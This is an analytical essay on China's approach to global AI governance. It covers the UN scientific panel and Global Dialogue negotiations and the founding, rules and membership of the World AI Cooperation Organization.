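The UN's larger project on AI came from its own advisory body, not from China. In September 2024 the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and member states committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on how the two would work. Those negotiations produced the best record of what China wanted from the UN and what it wanted excluded.

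In March 2025 Iraq set out the joint position of the Group of 77 (2025) and China. They wanted government representatives to form the panel's plenary and member states to elect its bureau, with independent scientists in working groups underneath. They "strongly" rejected a selection committee. They proposed two tracks for the Dialogue, one for governments to discuss regulation and another for companies, academics and civil society to offer technical and ethical advice. They objected to calling the two tracks "connected".

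The drafts moved partly towards the position of the Group of 77 and China. An early revision included an independent committee to help choose the panel and a Dialogue fully open to non-governmental participants, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by GPD, a digital rights organisation. GPD complained that the June draft gave states more control over appointments and cut outside participation to a single plenary segment. The Group of 77 and China still would not support that draft.

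The Assembly adopted a compromise on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 experts and no plenary of government representatives above them, but the Assembly must approve the list of names. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records satisfaction on both sides. Denmark, for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence, while Iraq said that the Group of 77 and China had shown "considerable flexibility". The United States let the AI text pass without a vote, although the same morning it forced a vote on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

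On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach", criticized the selection as opaque, and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Secretary-General António Guterres said that he had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

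Lovelace's worry about authority seems misplaced, because the panel has no authority. It has two Chinese and two American members, and its co-chairs declined even to recommend policies in their first report, arguing that this would politicize the evidence. Tanner and colleagues note a finding in the report that is awkward for both countries: the United States has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. China negotiates alongside the developing countries, but most of them share the remaining 10%, roughly, with Europe, Japan and the rest of the world.

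### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from business, civil society and research. More than 80 of those countries must have belonged to none of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's 2024 count. The United States took part at working level.

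China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked for a focus on capacity-building and for the UN to remain the "main channel", a term also used in the 2025 Action Plan. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) also reports his definition of digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". Many governments would agree with that principle, which also suits China because it has AI products to sell.

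The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, but no negotiated commitments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement that countries need capacity as well as access, that large divides persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. A proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues" would link existing initiatives so that, for example, a developer could show compliance in several countries without repeating every test. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this is useful for other countries but cannot bind the United States or China. The Assembly has mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

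### Why China prefers the UN

China says it favours the UN because every state has a voice there. Basu argues that China wants a state-centred system and increasingly believes it can control the UN. The record supports part of each explanation.

The attendance in Geneva and the vote of 117 to 2 show that many governments want the UN involved, whatever China's motives. China's gains there fall short of control. It accepted "equal opportunities" in place of an equal right, and it did not get a panel run by governments.

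But the Group of 77 and China opposed putting companies and civil society in the same track as governments, even though every country would still have had a seat. This is the best evidence that they wanted states to have more power than other participants, as well as being equal to one another. In Geneva the Group again insisted that member states "must remain at the centre".

This position should be attributed to China with caution, because it belonged to a coalition and the public statements do not show who pushed for which part. Developing countries also have their own reasons to be wary of the multistakeholder model, since the best-funded companies and campaign groups are mostly Western. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the influence of American technology firms may unsettle some of these governments. Zambia's government, for example, could reasonably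 fear that open participation would give Microsoft more influence than Zambia. Chinese writers also do not all want states to do everything. Li Yan, in the journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, credits the technical community with an ability to rise above national interests.

The choice of forum also affects the agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China therefore has a practical reason to prefer a forum where governments decide, whether or not it also wants to silence critics.

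China probably has motives beyond giving every state a voice, though, since that aim alone would have given it little need for WAICO, which is outside the UN system. Ma said in 2025 that he expected WAICO and the Global Dialogue to reinforce each other. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

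## The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only part of China's programme that other governments can formally join. China counted 38 founding members by November 2026. The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect, and only China is known to have ratified it, so the organisation does not legally exist yet.

### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang gave almost no detail when he proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea on 1 November 2025 in South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. In June 2026 China said it was speeding up preparations, according to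 Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. Xi announced the new body at WAIC the next day, in what Graylin and colleagues describe as his first keynote in the event's nine years. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against "new historical injustice". He also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI safe. A leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo that this part of the speech "could have been written by me".

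Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to China's state broadcaster. On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave the figure as 38, in remarks reported by Xinhua. One more country may have joined between August and November, though Guo did not name one. He called all 38 "founding members", including those that signed after the first day.

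The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Guo said China was the first state to do so, and no other appears to have followed. On 15 November the state newspaper Economic Daily still described the organisation as being set up. China has not announced a head, a budget or a date for the first Council meeting. Four months is not long for a treaty to take effect, though, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is nearly two years older, has not taken effect either.

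### What the agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Its stated purposes are to make AI available to all, create a "non-discriminatory" environment for its development, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. It also lists what WAICO will do, which includes:

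- matching suppliers of AI with buyers among the members
- capacity-building
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint research and open-source work
- helping global governance converge with the UN process.

China is by far the largest AI producer among the members, so the matching service would presumably sell mostly Chinese products.

Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. The Council, which consists of the member states, takes all decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" and can set up working groups and admit observers. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists non-member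 states and intergovernmental organisations as possible observers. It mentions no observer role for companies or campaign groups, which fits China's preference for governance by states.

A quorum is two-thirds of all members. The Council must first seek consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. In a body of 38, a quorum would be 26, and 18 of those members, less than half the full membership, could carry a decision. China has no veto under this rule and would need twelve allies to block a proposal at a full meeting.

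Magliveras worries more about the early months, because the treaty takes effect with only three ratifications. Two members would then be a quorum, and because decisions need a two-thirds majority, both would have to agree unless one abstained. Magliveras calculates that a single vote could pass a decision, which is slightly wrong, but he is right that two governments could run the whole organisation. They could also settle much before others joined, because the agreement leaves the Council to write the financial regulations and, presumably, the rules of procedure.

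Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes with an extra one for the poorest. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects, and the Council may accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided that it does not distort WAICO's purposes. These provisions do not cap what one donor may give, so in principle China or a Chinese company could fund most of the work, regardless of the voting rules. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice and still owes any unpaid contributions.

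None of the articles that Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, report an accident or adopt a technical standard. He thinks WAICO might later issue binding guidelines without a new treaty, but he cites no article that would oblige members to follow them. Although WAICO is a treaty organisation, it so far places no greater demands on its members over safety and standards than the voluntary OECD principles do.

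### Promises and delivery

China made most of its promises in Xi's speech. Caixin Global lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. It also lists AI cooperation centres with six groups of states: ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the Arab League, the African Union, CELAC in Latin America, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

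The training offer of 1,000 places a year is small for its purpose. If China divided the places evenly among the 130-odd countries in the Group of 77, each would get fewer than eight. Training eight well-chosen officials could help a small regulator in Togo or Lesotho a lot, but it would not give either country an AI industry. The Group of 77 itself asked donors to move beyond such "isolated training activities".

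Also on 17 July, China's economic planning agency published an eight-point Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not mention WAICO. If that is right, China wrote WAICO's to-do list before the Council could meet to discuss it.

So far, China has delivered mostly the organisation's legal groundwork, a signed treaty and one ratification. There seems to be no public count of training places filled or Mazu systems installed under these pledges. The programme runs until 2031, so it is early to expect many, but China made the pledges in its own name and can start fulfilling them without waiting for the treaty. China has tied only one benefit to membership, the commerce ministry's offer of easier technology exports for WAICO's joint work,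 and that offer depends on export rules that are still in draft.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC names the first 37 members and groups them by region, counting Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
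| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo Republic, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government-linked centre quoted by SESEC estimates that these countries have nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to about two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the countries' combined population. Chatham House describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, although the term does not usually include Russia, Belarus or Serbia.

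No G7 or OECD member is on the list, which was predictable, but several other absences must disappoint Beijing. India, which belongs to BRICS and hosted the 2026 AI summit, has not signed. Nor have Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico or Argentina, unless one of them is the unnamed thirty-eighth member. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the launch, but his country is not on the list. Thirteen of Africa's 54 states have joined.

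WAICO reaches some of the countries that other initiatives had missed. Nine of the 37 states that have joined WAICO already took part in at least one of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024, so at most 28 of the 118 states that belonged to none of the seven are now members. That is a real gain in representation, but at least 90 of the 118 remain outside WAICO.

Serbia is the member that worries European critics most. It is a candidate for EU membership, belongs to the Council of Europe and is a member of GPAI, whose 2024 summit it hosted in Belgrade. Signing WAICO's agreement did not affect these ties, because nothing in the agreement conflicts with Serbia's commitments to those bodies. To join the EU, however, Serbia would have to apply the EU's AI Act. WAICO currently has no technical standards, but if its members adopted some that were incompatible with the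 Act, Serbia would have to choose between the standards and the Act.

Brazil is in a similar position with more bargaining power. It adheres to the OECD principles, belongs to GPAI and the G20, signed the Bletchley declaration, and is a founding member of BRICS. Four months after Brazil joined WAICO, the United States named it as one of five countries that need licences for advanced chips. WAICO membership does not explain that choice, since Indonesia and Malaysia had signed but Singapore and Thailand had not. Still, the licence requirement gives Brazil an obvious reason to maintain ties with a second supplier.

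Senegal belongs to GPAI as well, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024. For these four countries, at least, WAICO supplements Western-led arrangements.

In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not "backed the new institutional architecture" that China proposed. That was out of date two months later, when more than thirty of them had signed a treaty, which is about as explicit as diplomatic backing gets short of ratification. His broader judgement has held up better. He expected developing countries to use Chinese products and attend Chinese meetings without adopting all of China's views, and to keep dealing with the United States and the EU. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are doing more or less that. Ratification will be a better test of support than signature, because it brings a financial obligation.

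### State control and repackaged projects

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that WAICO will make state control of information seem normal. He explains how in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments collected by the Central European think tank CEIAS. Institutions bring governments together, train officials, set standards and build networks, and over the years this shapes what counts as best practice. WAICO would not have to replace any existing forum to have this effect, because members could pick up China's approach through WAICO and then promote it in more important forums.

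The mechanism is plausible, since the OECD's definition of an AI system spread to other countries' laws similarly. The evidence that WAICO will spread censorship is weaker. WAICO's stated purposes include "ethical and trustworthy" AI, and the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, has no provision for members to control information. Brazil and South Africa have courts and newspapers that would resist an attempt to import Chinese rules. But the agreement has no human rights condition, and observer status is apparently not open to groups like Caster's, so few participants would object if the training did teach censorship. The content of the courses will therefore matter more than the treaty's wording, and China has said little about it. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

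In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly about rules. It seems to her to be an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. The record so far supports her view. Basu mentions a China-BRICS AI centre, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and a China-Laos centre for AI innovation, both of which predate the treaty. Xi's new centres would also work through ASEAN, the African Union and other existing groups, so it is not obvious what WAICO adds to them.

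The organization could give smaller countries a vote, which they don't have in bilateral deals. Laos, for example, negotiates such deals alone with China, which has about 180 times its population. In the Council, Laos could compare offers with 37 other members, and a large enough group could outvote China on how to spend the budget, though members may not dare to do this because China is their main donor.

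If Blablová is right, Caster's fear becomes less urgent but does not disappear, because Caster expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, and that could happen without WAICO. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety if it encouraged stricter testing, since some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

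The members' own reasons are mostly practical. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, welcomes common technical standards and rules that take account of less advanced countries. None of this requires agreement with China about censorship, though some of these governments already censor heavily.

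### Whether WAICO is itself exclusive

China accuses the West of making AI rules in closed groups, so critics ask whether the same is true of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai, sits outside the UN, and has no major Western democracy as a member.

WAICO's entry rules are open. Unlike GPAI and the Council of Europe convention, it sets no human rights conditions, and if its ordinary voting rule covers admissions, no single member can block an applicant. There is no sign that it has refused anyone. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would be excluded because China does not regard it as a state, but the UN does not admit it either. WAICO's location in China is little evidence that it is a Chinese body, since the OECD is based in Paris and is not considered French.

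Guterres warmly welcomed WAICO, calling it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support helps China, but it was the Secretary-General's opinion, not a decision by the UN's members. His remark about seats also supports the case for the UN, where every nation already has one. On the same visit, he promoted a UN fund for AI development that would pay for much of what WAICO promises.

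In a report with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin sets out two readings of this overlap. In the first, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on it before the UN produces anything binding, and the absence of Western democracies "is the point". In the second, WAICO and the UN fund would do similar work and could be combined. He thinks the first is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do, and he recommends that Western governments take observer seats instead of boycotting it. The claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with Article 10, which would let those democracies apply, but China may have allowed this because it was confident that they would not.

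A better complaint is that China is shaping the organisation before most members have a say. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". China proposed it, hosts it, ratified first and has published what looks like its work plan. A country that joins in 2028 could complain, as China does of Western-led groups, that others had already written the rules, though it would at least get a vote on changing them. The next two ratifications matter because those governments can write the first rules with China and, if both attend and agree, outvote it.
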